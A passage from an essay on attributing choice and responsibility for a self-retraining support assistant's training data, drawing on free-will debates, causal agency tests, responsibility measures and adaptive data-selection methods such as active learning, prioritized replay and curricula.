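Compatibilists have two main ways to reply. One is to start with the ordinary case and reason back to the cases of manipulation. Michael McKenna argues that it is far from obvious that the ordinary Plum is not responsible. If the cases are alike in every way that matters, a Plum whom neuroscientists control might be responsible too. John Martin Fischer argues similarly that if Ernie would be responsible after an ordinary conception, a goddess's intentions thirty years earlier should not change that.

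The other reply is that manipulation does make a difference. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that a manipulator is the source of an action in a way that ordinary background causes are not, because the action depends so reliably on what the manipulator wants. For example, if Mary had been going to live in a different town, Diana would have built a different zygote and still brought about the event she wanted. Pereboom answers replies that depend on there being a manipulator by asking readers to replace the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. He thinks readers will still excuse Plum.

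This debate is about freedom and blame, but it also helps with attribution. Diana fully meets the better premise, since she knows what her zygote will lead to and makes it for that purpose, so it is fair to say she chose the event. The retailer's designers are in a very different position. If the customer had asked about the kettle more plainly, conversation 4,812 would have dropped out of the hundred, and the designers would have done nothing to put it back.

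The debate also shows a gap in the rule-author argument. Diana chose the event, but Ernie also made a decision, and the two sides disagree about whether he made it freely. So even when a designer has chosen an outcome, someone else may have chosen it too. This doesn't show that the ranking program makes choices, since it doesn't deliberate. But the designers of a more sophisticated system could not show that it made no choice merely by proving that they had planned the result.

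Samuel's claim that the only alternatives to his view were magic and an illusory human will seems weaker given compatibilism, which accepts neither. Compatibilists think a person can have a will even if their actions follow from earlier causes as strictly as a machine's do. On their view, outside causes alone don't disqualify a machine from choosing. If a machine can't choose, the reason must be something about how it works, such as an inability to weigh options.

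Incompatibilism does not help Samuel much either. If determinism is true and rules out responsibility, the designers were not responsible for writing the ranking rule, and responsibility for conversation 4,812 cannot pass back to them. Samuel needs the chain of causes to stop with the programmers, but he gives no reason why it should.

### Does unpredictability make the choice the machine's?

The opposite argument is that the assistant must have made the choice itself, because nobody could have said in advance which conversations it would train on.

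Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci made a formal test out of a similar idea in 2001 and named it after Lovelace. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives its three conditions. An artificial agent passes if:

- it produces some output;
- the output comes from processes that the agent can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke;
- the agent's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output.

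The support assistant's selections meet the first two conditions, because the program would pick the same hundred again given the same weights and conversations. They fail the third, because any designer can explain them as a simple sort.

Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass the test, because anyone able to build the machine could, given enough time, also explain its output. A machine that learns would fail too, because its designer could work out what data it must have learned from.

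Whether this criticism is right depends on what counts as an explanation. If rerunning the arithmetic is enough, the designers of a large language model can explain everything it writes, provided they have kept the weights and the inputs. If an explanation has to be something a person can follow, the designers often can't explain even a simple mistake, and the model would pass the test by producing nonsense. Neither standard separates outputs that the model chose from outputs that it didn't.

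Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator asks the agent for something creative, such as a story in which a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, and checks whether the result meets the requirements. A system can pass this version, unlike the original, but the test now measures what the system can do rather than who chose the result.

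Unpredictability does not prove that a system made a choice. Nobody can predict how a fair die will land, but when it lands on six, neither the die nor the player who threw it chose the six. So if the designers did not make a choice, either the system made it or no one did. Predictability does not rule out choice either. The diner still chooses the hake even if a friend who has often eaten with her knows that she will order it.

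Unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took in one sixteen-figure number and replied with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Turing had the program, so he could have worked out any reply by hand. If unpredictability made a reply the machine's choice, the same reply would be the machine's choice for someone without the program but not for Turing.

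Turing noticed something similar about intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1948 report in which he wrote that one person might consider a thing intelligent and another might not, because the second had "found out the rules of its behaviour". This may be acceptable for a judgement about intelligence, which Turing thought depended partly on the observer's state of mind, but a ban should not depend on what an observer knows. If a clerk at the retailer ran the ranking program on a copy of the data an hour early, she would know the night's hundred, but this would not change who had selected it.

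Delacroix thinks Turing dealt with surprise too quickly. Many events are surprising only because nobody anticipated them, while others make people reconsider their understanding of the world or their place in it. But even this deeper kind of surprise is a fact about the observer. A gambler who saw a die land on six forty times in a row might have to rethink a great deal, even though the die had not chosen anything.

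The designers' ignorance does count against the claim that they chose the particular conversations, but it is no evidence that the assistant did.

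## Formal tests of whose choice it was

Researchers have proposed tests of who made a choice that rely on an experiment or a calculation instead of intuition. These are more exact than looking at who wrote a rule or whether they failed to predict its results, neither of which settles the question. One test checks whether a selection rule would change if its picks began to have different effects. Another counts how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one party. A third measures how much of the variation in the outcome came from people. Nobody designed these tests for training data, but all three can be applied to the support assistant, and they give different results.

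### Would the rule adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock just big enough to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

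Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph to turn the definition into an experiment. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. The mechanised version adds a second node for each variable, called its mechanism, which describes how the variable depends on its causes.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

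0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes the mechanism for the cheese, so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The odds reverse and the mouse starts going left. Because its decision rule responded to the new mechanism, the graph gets an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule. If the experimenter had moved the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse had settled into its habits, the mouse could not have adapted and the experimenter would have learned nothing about agency.

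Two further checks separate decisions from other reactions, and ends from means:

- **Cut the choice off from its effects.** If the mouse lands in a random square whatever it does, it has no reason to keep track of the cheese. If its response to the cheese's location disappears, the mouse was adapting because of what its choice would bring about, and the choice counts as a decision.
- **Cut a possible goal off from whatever it leads to.** If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position was therefore only a means. The cheese passes this check, so it counts as the goal.

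### Two selection rules under the test

For the support assistant, the variables are the current weights, the day's pool of conversations, the hundred that the program picks, and the assistant's accuracy the next day. Suppose the staff who settle the hardest cases start getting them wrong, so that training on uncertain conversations makes the assistant worse. A month later, the ranking program still picks the hundred conversations with the lowest confidence. The conversations differ because the weights have changed, but the program applies the same rule to the weights and the pool. It has not adapted, so its picks are not decisions in this sense.

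If the designers had known that uncertain cases would come with wrong answers, they presumably would have adapted by writing another rule. The test therefore identifies the design team as the agent, with the ranking program as its instrument.

A different program might divide the 100 places between uncertain conversations and conversations that ended in a complaint. Each week, it trains one trial copy of the model on each group, tests both copies on the same 1,000 settled cases, and divides the places in proportion to each copy's improvement. If uncertain conversations add three percentage points of accuracy and complaints add one, the split is 75 to 25. When the staff start making mistakes, training on the uncertain conversations lowers accuracy, so the program counts their improvement as zero and gives all 100 places to complaints.

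This program adapts because of what its selections lead to. If training stopped having any effect, every measured improvement would be zero and the program would have nothing to respond to. So its selections count as decisions under the test, with accuracy as their goal.

But the designers chose that goal, along with the 1,000 test cases. If training on complaints made the assistant rude, and none of the test cases measured rudeness, the program would continue, whereas the designers would intervene if they noticed. The program is an agent with respect to accuracy but not politeness. A system can therefore make its own selections to pursue a goal that somebody else set.

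### Counting the people who built it

The verdict on the fixed rule depends on whether its designers count as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think it often makes sense to include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

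The same definition applies to reinforcement learning. Developers often freeze the policy after training, meaning they stop changing its weights. If its actions then began to have different effects, the frozen policy would generally stay the same, so it is not an agent by this definition. The training process is an agent, because training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. Language models complicate this, since a model with frozen weights may still change its behaviour when told that circumstances have changed, much as a person would.

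Including the creation process shows what the designers would have done if they had known. It doesn't show that anybody would change the rule today. If the retailer checked the assistant's accuracy every Friday and was ready to stop the nightly job, somebody would be adapting. But the retailer has left the job running and doesn't check the assistant's accuracy. If the picks became harmful next month, neither the program nor any person would respond, and the assistant would keep changing under the same rule.

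The method also has trouble distinguishing agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a game in which a human and a robot have the same goal, and it wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. This is a problem for attribution because designers usually try to give a system their own goal. If the retailer's designers adjusted the program by hand to improve the same accuracy score, the method could detect that both were making decisions but could not identify which decisions each had made.

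### The verdict depends on the diagram

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. In the retailer's case, a small change to the diagram can reverse either verdict.

The program that shares out places by measured improvement no longer counts as an agent if the modeller adds the two improvements to the graph as a variable. The program then turns them into a split by a fixed formula, so improvements of three and one always give 75 and 25. Someone who agreed with Arthur Samuel could draw the graph this way for any program, because every program follows a fixed rule if enough of its internal state counts as input.

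The opposite can happen with the "least sure" rule. If the modeller leaves the weights out of the graph, it shows only a pool as input and a hundred picks as output. Harmful training changes the weights, so the rule picks differently from the same pool and can look adaptive.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgement about whether a system has agency depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, which causal variables they use, and what they count as a meaningful goal or as adaptation. For example, a policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy counts.

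Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores a system by how well an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Wandering at random gets it there as well as any plan, so whether the mouse is "seeking" the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. Another weakness of a score based on predicted behaviour is that the "least sure" rule could score well as long as uncertain conversations happened to be the most useful, even though it would not adapt if they stopped being useful.

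These criticisms show that a verdict needs a stated set of variables, but they don't make the test arbitrary. Once two people agree on the variables, they can run the experiment to see whether the rule responds, and in what direction. After the staff start making mistakes, the program that measures improvement moves towards conversations that help. The "least sure" program's picks drift as the weights change, but they don't tend to get better. That difference is a good reason to treat only the first program as choosing.

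*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* but also requires a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The program that measures improvement does this crudely, through its weekly record of what each group of conversations achieved, while the ranking program doesn't do it at all.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend the approach to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat several parts as one agent if a simpler model containing that single agent correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes on the parts. Anything, even a sieve, behaves "rationally" if its supposed goal values every outcome equally, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything cannot together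 form a non-trivial agent. If those conditions hold for the retailer, combining the fixed ranking program with an equally fixed scheduler does not create a chooser.

The extension also applies to "the design team", since it is a group. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, and tried to predict how those levels would change when the citizens' preferences did. When the countries used median voting, treating each country as a single agent reduced the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming no response. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the same approach did 9% worse than that baseline. By analogy, it may be reasonable to speak of what the design team would have done if its members settle disagreements in a consistent way, but less so if the decision depends on who happened to be at work that day.

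### How much depended on each party

The next measure looks backwards at a single outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the observation that a voter seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. They define a party's degree of responsibility as

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to reach a situation in which the outcome depends on that party. If the party was not a cause of the outcome at all, the degree is 0. In the 6–5 election, any winning voter could have reversed the result by switching, so *k* = 0 and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so each has degree 1/6.

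Suppose the retailer replaces its ranking with a vote, so that a conversation goes into training if it gets at least two of three flags. It gets the first if it matches a keyword filter that the designers wrote, and the second if the model's confidence is low. A staff member reads the conversation and decides whether to add the third.

If all three flags are up, lowering any one of them leaves two, and the conversation still goes in. The outcome depends on a given flag only once one of the others is lowered, so *k* = 1, and the filter, the model's score and the reviewer each have degree 1/2.

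If only the filter and the model flag the conversation, removing either flag keeps it out. So *k* = 0 for both and each has degree 1, while the reviewer has degree 0.

These degrees add up to 1.5 in one case and 2 in the other, so they are not shares of a whole. They are also the same whether a flag belongs to a person or a program. In the original nightly job, conversation 4,812 would have stayed out of the hundred if the designers had written a suitably different rule, if the model had been more confident, if the retailer had switched the job off, or if the customer had asked a plainer question. All four causes have degree 1, including the customer's phrasing, even though the customer did not choose the conversation for selection. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a party could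 have chosen.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, because normality affects which causes people pick out. This might make matters worse here by drawing attention to the customer instead of the designers, since the customer's phrasing was unusual while the ranking rule runs every night.

#### The order of the checks

This measure also depends on the choice of model. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. A simple model that records only who threw gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0. It gives Suzy 1 if it allows the far-fetched possibility that Billy's accurate throw would have missed, and 1/2 if it doesn't.

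The same thing happens with the flags if the program reads them in order and stops as soon as it has counted two. When all three are up, the program never counts the reviewer's flag. In a model that records which flags the program counted, the reviewer gets 0 instead of 1/2, although the reviewer did the same work. An auditor using this measure would need to know how the program counts flags as well as which flags were up.

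#### Sharing the credit, and preventing the outcome

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases its degrees of responsibility on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. In its simplest form, the method goes through every order in which the flags could go up and credits the flag that brings the total to two. With three flags up, there are six orders, and each flag comes second in two of them, so each gets 1/3. With two flags up, each gets 1/2. These numbers add up to 1, so they are easier to read as shares.

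*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) objects that methods based on actual causes or Shapley values tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed most. It proposes considering what each party could be expected to know. This would help distinguish the reviewer, who read the conversation, from the designers, who never saw it.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) counts a party as responsible only if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If no party had such a strategy, there is a responsibility gap. Suppose the filter, the model and the reviewer raise their flags in that order, and all three go up. The filter could not have kept the conversation out by leaving its flag down, because the other two could still have raised theirs. Once the filter's flag was up, the model could not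 have kept the conversation out either, because the reviewer could still have raised the second flag. The reviewer could not have done so either, because two flags were already up by its turn. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each party 1/2 in this case, but under the 2025 paper's test none of them is responsible.

Simultaneous decisions make such gaps more likely. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that can each pollute a river. If they decide at the same time, there is a gap whenever at least one pollutes. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) discusses a similar case with three factories and says simultaneous decisions are probably the worst arrangement for holding individuals responsible. A retailer that wants the reviewer to be answerable for the training data could let the reviewer decide last, with the power to reject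 any conversation.

#### What the designers could expect

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party could expect to have, given what it knew before acting. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. Only that marksman is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

For designers who knew nothing about Tuesday's customers, conversation 4,812 had a 100 in 10,000 chance of being selected, so their degree of blame for its selection is about 0.01. Suppose that one settled record in every thousand contains a mistake. The nightly job trains on 36,500 conversations a year, so the designers could expect about 36 of them to contain mistakes, and it is practically certain that at least one will. Their degree of blame for the system training on at least one mistake is therefore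 close to 1. This difference matches the earlier distinction between choosing an item and choosing under a description.

### Measuring the human share in bits

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) criticise the 1/(*k* + 1) measure for being deterministic and applying only after the event. They wanted a measure engineers could use while designing a system, so they averaged over everything that might happen.

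Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an outcome *Z* whose possible values have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. If *Y* stands for everything the automated part of a system observes, works out and recommends, the human share of responsibility is

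Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows everything about the automated part. The human share is 0 if no uncertainty remains, and 1 if knowing about the automated part doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, while a human operator decides whether to fire. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and both weigh mistakes the same way, the human share falls below 20%. If the machine is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, because a rational operator almost always follows its advice. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a "human in the loop" does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

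#### The assistant's 803 bits

If all 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ possible hundreds are equally likely, a night's selection has an entropy of

log₂(6.5 × 10²⁴¹) ≈ 803 bits

Suppose the designers chose the "least sure" rule from a list of four possible rules. That choice supplies at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) offers a related formula, which divides the information shared by a person's input and the output by the total information in the output. By either measure, the designers' share is about 2/803, or 0.25%. The retailer's share is zero on an ordinary night, because the program determines the hundred without the retailer.

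This entropy figure does not show that the assistant chose the other 99.75%. A program that drew 100 conversations completely at random would also produce 803 bits without choosing anything. Entropy measures only how many alternatives there were and how evenly the probability was spread among them.

A large human share also does not show that a person made the choice. If the random sampler starts from a 32-bit seed, it can produce at most about 4.3 billion different selections, so a night's selection has no more than 32 bits of entropy instead of 803. If a clerk types in a random seed each night, all of those bits come from the clerk, and Douer and Meyer's formula gives a human share of 100%. But the clerk, like the designer who entered 42 as the seed, determines the selection without choosing what is in it.

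The 803 bits, like unpredictability, depend on what the observer knows. Somebody who knew that the hundred would come from the day's 1,000 questions about kettles and refunds would have only about 464 bits of uncertainty, and somebody with the rule, the weights and the pool would have none. The designers' choice of rule would be the same in every case, but its share of the total would change.

Finally, the number of bits is a poor measure of a party's power. Suppose the retailer had to approve each night's batch of a hundred, and rejected one batch in a hundred at random. That decision has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, roughly a hundredth of one per cent of the total, but the retailer could have stopped every update. A rarely used veto scores close to zero on this measure, although it may be the most important control in the system.

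Douer and Meyer's model also assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time. The support assistant breaks this assumption because it retrains every night. For such systems, Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the measure at intervals and checking whether the result settles. The model also assumes that the system contains no random noise, so whatever the automated part doesn't explain must come from the human. A random sampler with no human input would break that assumption, and the formula would treat its noise as a human contribution.

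A newer paper, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), measures influence in each direction separately. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations can influence it, and its empowerment is how much it can influence what it observes. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. For the support assistant, these measures would distinguish the customers' influence on the weights from the assistant's influence on what customers ask next, but they still would not measure choice.

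### Where the measures disagree

The table applies the three measures to the two selection rules and to a random sampler whose seed a clerk types in.

| Case | Adaptation test (Kenton and colleagues) | Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Human share of the entropy (Douer and Meyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Least sure" rule | The program does not choose; the design team does, if it counts as part of the system | 1 for the rule, and 1 for the model's low confidence | About 0.25%, if the designers chose among four rules |
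| Rule that follows measured improvement | The program chooses, for a goal that the designers set | 1 for each thing the pick depended on | About 0.25%, on the same assumption |
| Random sampler with a typed seed | The program does not choose, and neither does the clerk | 1 for the sampling rule, and 1 for the seed | 100% |

Only the adaptation test distinguishes the first two rows. It is also closest to Dretske's account of having a reason, because it tests whether a selection happens because of what it leads to. The other two measures have narrower uses. The degree of responsibility can show whether a reviewer's flag made a difference in a particular case, and the entropy measure can show a designer that the person who approves updates almost never disagrees with the program. Neither can identify a chooser unless someone has already decided which causes are capable of choosing.

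The adaptation test relies on the strongest assumptions. Its proof of correctness requires that agents always pick the best available policy. The program that shares out places in proportion doesn't meet this requirement, since the best policy might give every place to the more useful group. The proof also requires that an experimenter can change any mechanism and that the agent can learn about the change. For the retailer's assistant, this would mean running a copy of the whole system on deliberately harmful training data for long enough to see whether the selection rule responded. The night's logs would be enough to calculate a degree of responsibility, but not to show what the rule would have done if its picks had started to do harm.

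## Selection rules that humans write

Designers most plausibly choose what a system learns when they deliberately write the selection rule, test it and publish the formula. Researchers have written such rules for decades. Some rules pick examples that a model is unsure about, while others pick its next exercise, its opponent or its goal.

Older accounts of machine learning already graded these arrangements. In lecture notes that review Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, Riddle (1999) describes the "degree to which learner controls the sequence of training examples", using three ways to learn a board game:

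- a teacher picks informative positions and supplies the correct moves;
- the learner proposes positions that it finds confusing and asks the teacher for the correct moves;
- the learner plays against itself without a teacher, and may have "complete control".

The support assistant is closest to the middle arrangement, with the retailer's records in place of the teacher. But even "complete control" means control only over examples. A program that plays against itself does not choose the game, decide what counts as winning, or write the procedure that turns results into new weights.

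*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) uses "bias" for anything that influences which hypotheses a learner forms or prefers. Suppose a learner sees that a small blue cube is stable on a table and a small red sphere rolls off. If it prefers to consider size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it considers only shape, it may conclude that cubes are. Some systems change their bias partway through learning, and the paper distinguishes between moving to the next bias in a sequence that somebody fixed beforehand and using what the system has learned so far to evaluate the alternatives.

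Gordon and desJardins set aside the selection of training examples, but the same distinction applies to it. A schedule that moves from easy problems to hard ones is fixed before learning starts, whereas the retailer's rule depends on what the model has learned. Rules like the retailer's were slow to spread. In slides for the textbook, Mitchell (1997) listed learning "by active experimentation" as an opportunity for the future. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reported that most curricula in reinforcement learning were still fixed sequences of tasks.

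### Picking what the model is unsure about

The retailer's program ranks conversations by the probability of the model's best answer. Another common score is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Douer and Meyer used for the human share. Settles applies it to the model's prediction for a single item. If the model gives two answers a 50% chance each, the item scores 1 bit. A 90/10 prediction scores about 0.47 bits and a 99/1 prediction about 0.08, so a program that ranks by entropy picks the 50/50 item.

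Entropy and the retailer's score rank conversations the same way when there are only two possible answers, but they can rank them differently when there are more. Suppose the model gives two answers 50% each for one conversation, and gives one answer 55% and three others 15% each for another. The retailer's program would pick the first conversation because its top answer has a lower probability, 50% against 55%. An entropy program would pick the second because its entropy is higher, 1.71 bits against 1. Both programs fit the description "train on what the model is least sure about", so designers who have chosen only that description have not yet decided which conversation the assistant will learn from.

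Query by committee selects items by the disagreement among several models instead of the uncertainty of one. The models train on the same labelled examples but reach different hypotheses, and each votes on the answer to every new item. If disagreement is measured as the entropy of the votes, a 2–2 split in a committee of four scores 1 bit, a 3–1 split about 0.81, and a unanimous vote zero. Settles reports that researchers don't agree on the right committee size, though two or three models often work well. This method makes it harder to credit the selection to "the model", because an item can score high even when every member assigns high probability to its own answer, as long as those answers differ.

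Designers let the system choose examples because it has information that a teacher lacks. Markovitch and Scott (1993), in *Information Filtering*, point out that an example's value depends on what the learner has already learned, which the learner can access directly and a teacher cannot. Settles illustrates the benefit with 400 artificial data points from two overlapping groups. A classifier trained on 30 random points reached 70% accuracy, and one trained on 30 points chosen because the classifier was uncertain about them reached 90%.

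Designers still know a lot about what such a rule will do. For instance, uncertainty sampling tends to pick outliers, such as a garbled conversation unlike anything else customers ask. The model's prediction for it is uncertain, but learning the answer helps with little else. One way designers can correct for this without reading any conversations is to multiply each item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

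Designers also control what a system learns by choosing the pool of examples it can select from. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a program learning to read handwriting generated its own images for people to label, instead of picking from real samples. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable character, so people could not label them. Restricting the selection rule to real handwriting prevents this problem, whatever scores the rule assigns.

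### Replaying surprising moves

A program that learns Atari games by trial and error can store its past moves and learn from them again. Early versions picked stored moves at random. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, had the program replay surprising moves more often. They measured surprise by the size of the error in the program's estimate of a move's value, which is the same error that reinforcement learning uses to correct the estimate. If move *i* has priority *pᵢ*, the chance of picking it is

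*P*(*i*) = *pᵢ*ᵅ / Σₖ *pₖ*ᵅ

The designers set the exponent *α*, which controls how strongly the program favours surprising moves, those with large errors. If three stored moves have errors of 4, 1 and 1, the first move's chance of being chosen at *α* = 1 is 4/6, or 2/3. At *α* = 0.5, the formula uses the square roots 2, 1 and 1, so that chance falls to 1/2. At *α* = 0, every move has the same chance. Schaul and colleagues tried several settings on eight games and then used a single setting for all 57.

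The method roughly doubled the speed of learning. Adding it to an earlier Atari program improved scores on 41 of 49 games. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the formula to train language models.

After each replay, the program replaces the move's old priority with its new error. Suppose the first move's error falls from 4 to 1. At *α* = 1, the chance of replaying it drops from 2/3 to 1/3, and the chance of replaying each of the other two moves rises from 1/6 to 1/3, although nobody has changed those moves or the formula.

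Schaul and colleagues write that prioritised replay changes the distribution of training data "in an uncontrolled fashion", and so changes the values that the program's estimates settle on. Their correction gives less weight to moves that the program replays more often. In the example, the first move starts out four times as likely to be replayed as each of the others, so the full correction counts each replay of it a quarter as much as a replay of any other move. The designers can therefore cancel the average effect of the selection without knowing which moves the program selected. They chose to apply the full correction only at the end of training.

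In a smaller experiment, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the examples of the digits 0 to 4 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an image classifier on what was left. In one version, they corrected for the imbalance by giving errors on the rare digits a hundred times the weight. In another, they gave the program no information about the imbalance and had it revisit the examples it had got most wrong. The second version came close to the first on a balanced test. The designers had chosen the rule of revisiting large errors, and the program's own mistakes led it to train more on the rare digits.

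### Curricula that follow the learner

Other programs choose a type of task instead of a single example. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, let a program pick the next task, train a network on it, measure how much the network learned, and adjust its preferences. One of their measures, prediction gain, compares the network's penalty on an example before and after training on it:

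gain = *L*(*x*, *θ*) − *L*(*x*, *θ*′)

If the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.60, the gain is 0.09. A program that uses this measure responds to the effects of its own picks, so it would pass the adaptation test for the goal its designers gave it.

In one experiment, the network had to copy a string of 1 to 13 random bits a given number of times, also from 1 to 13. The designers supplied all 169 combinations as tasks but left the order to the program. Networks that trained only on the hardest task learned nothing. When the program chose tasks using the best of the measures, which tracked growth in the network's complexity, the network solved the hardest task about twice as fast as it did with randomly chosen tasks. The program concentrated on short strings with many repeats, then on long strings with few repeats, so the network faced the two difficulties separately.

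They had also supplied the measure, which mattered because some of the other measures did much worse than random picking on the same tasks.

#### An experiment with language models

In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. They sorted training problems into categories, usually by difficulty. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores every attempt, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the average score for that problem, divided by the standard deviation.

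Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p*. The standard deviation is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A correct attempt is 1 − *p* above the average and a wrong one is *p* below it, so the average size of the advantage is

[*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p*] / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*))

This average equals 1 when the model succeeds half the time, equals 0.6 when it succeeds 90% or 10% of the time, and approaches zero as success becomes certain or impossible. The program uses the average to keep a running score for each category and tends to pick categories with high scores. It then picks problems at random within the category. People defined the categories, but the model's results influence which one the program picks next.

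Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They compared their method with random order and a fixed order from easy to hard. For the three kinds of puzzle, they trained the models on easier levels and tested them on a harder one. The mathematics tests included the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

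| Test | Model size | Random order | Easy to hard | Adaptive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 3 billion | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Countdown | 7 billion | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 3 billion | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| Zebra | 7 billion | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D (infer a rule from examples) | 3 billion | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| ARC-1D | 7 billion | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
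| AIME 2024 | 3 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 7 billion | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

The adaptive order did best on all four tests for the smaller model, but random order did better on two of them for the larger one. The AIME gains are also small in absolute terms, since 2.5 percentage points is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. But the last two columns give a comparison close to the one Gordon and desJardins described, between a sequence fixed before learning and one chosen from the results so far. The adaptive order did better in seven of the eight rows.

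The program generally started with problems of average or below-average difficulty and moved to harder ones as the model improved. It also gave harder problems to the larger model, although nobody had written separate schedules for the two models.

The "self-evolving" curriculum program scores each category using attempts the model made before the update, so the score does not measure whether the model is learning. If a bug made the grader mark answers in one category right or wrong at random, the model's success rate there would stay around 50%. The category would keep a top score and the curriculum program would keep picking it, even though the model could learn nothing from it.

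*CLPO* (2025) uses the model's current accuracy to sort problems into solved, medium and hard. It then rewrites selected problems to suit the model's ability, so it is a mixed case rather than pure selection.

### Goals from a list, and opponents from a mirror

Some systems pick the goals they practise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that in such a system "the agent creates its own goals". That wording can suggest more freedom than the system has.

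In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built a text game called Little-Zoo, in which a small language model follows instructions, such as to pick up an object or grow an animal. They gave it 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. For example, the model might be told to grow a lion in a scene without the water needed to grow plants. Only one goal in a thousand involved growing a carnivore.

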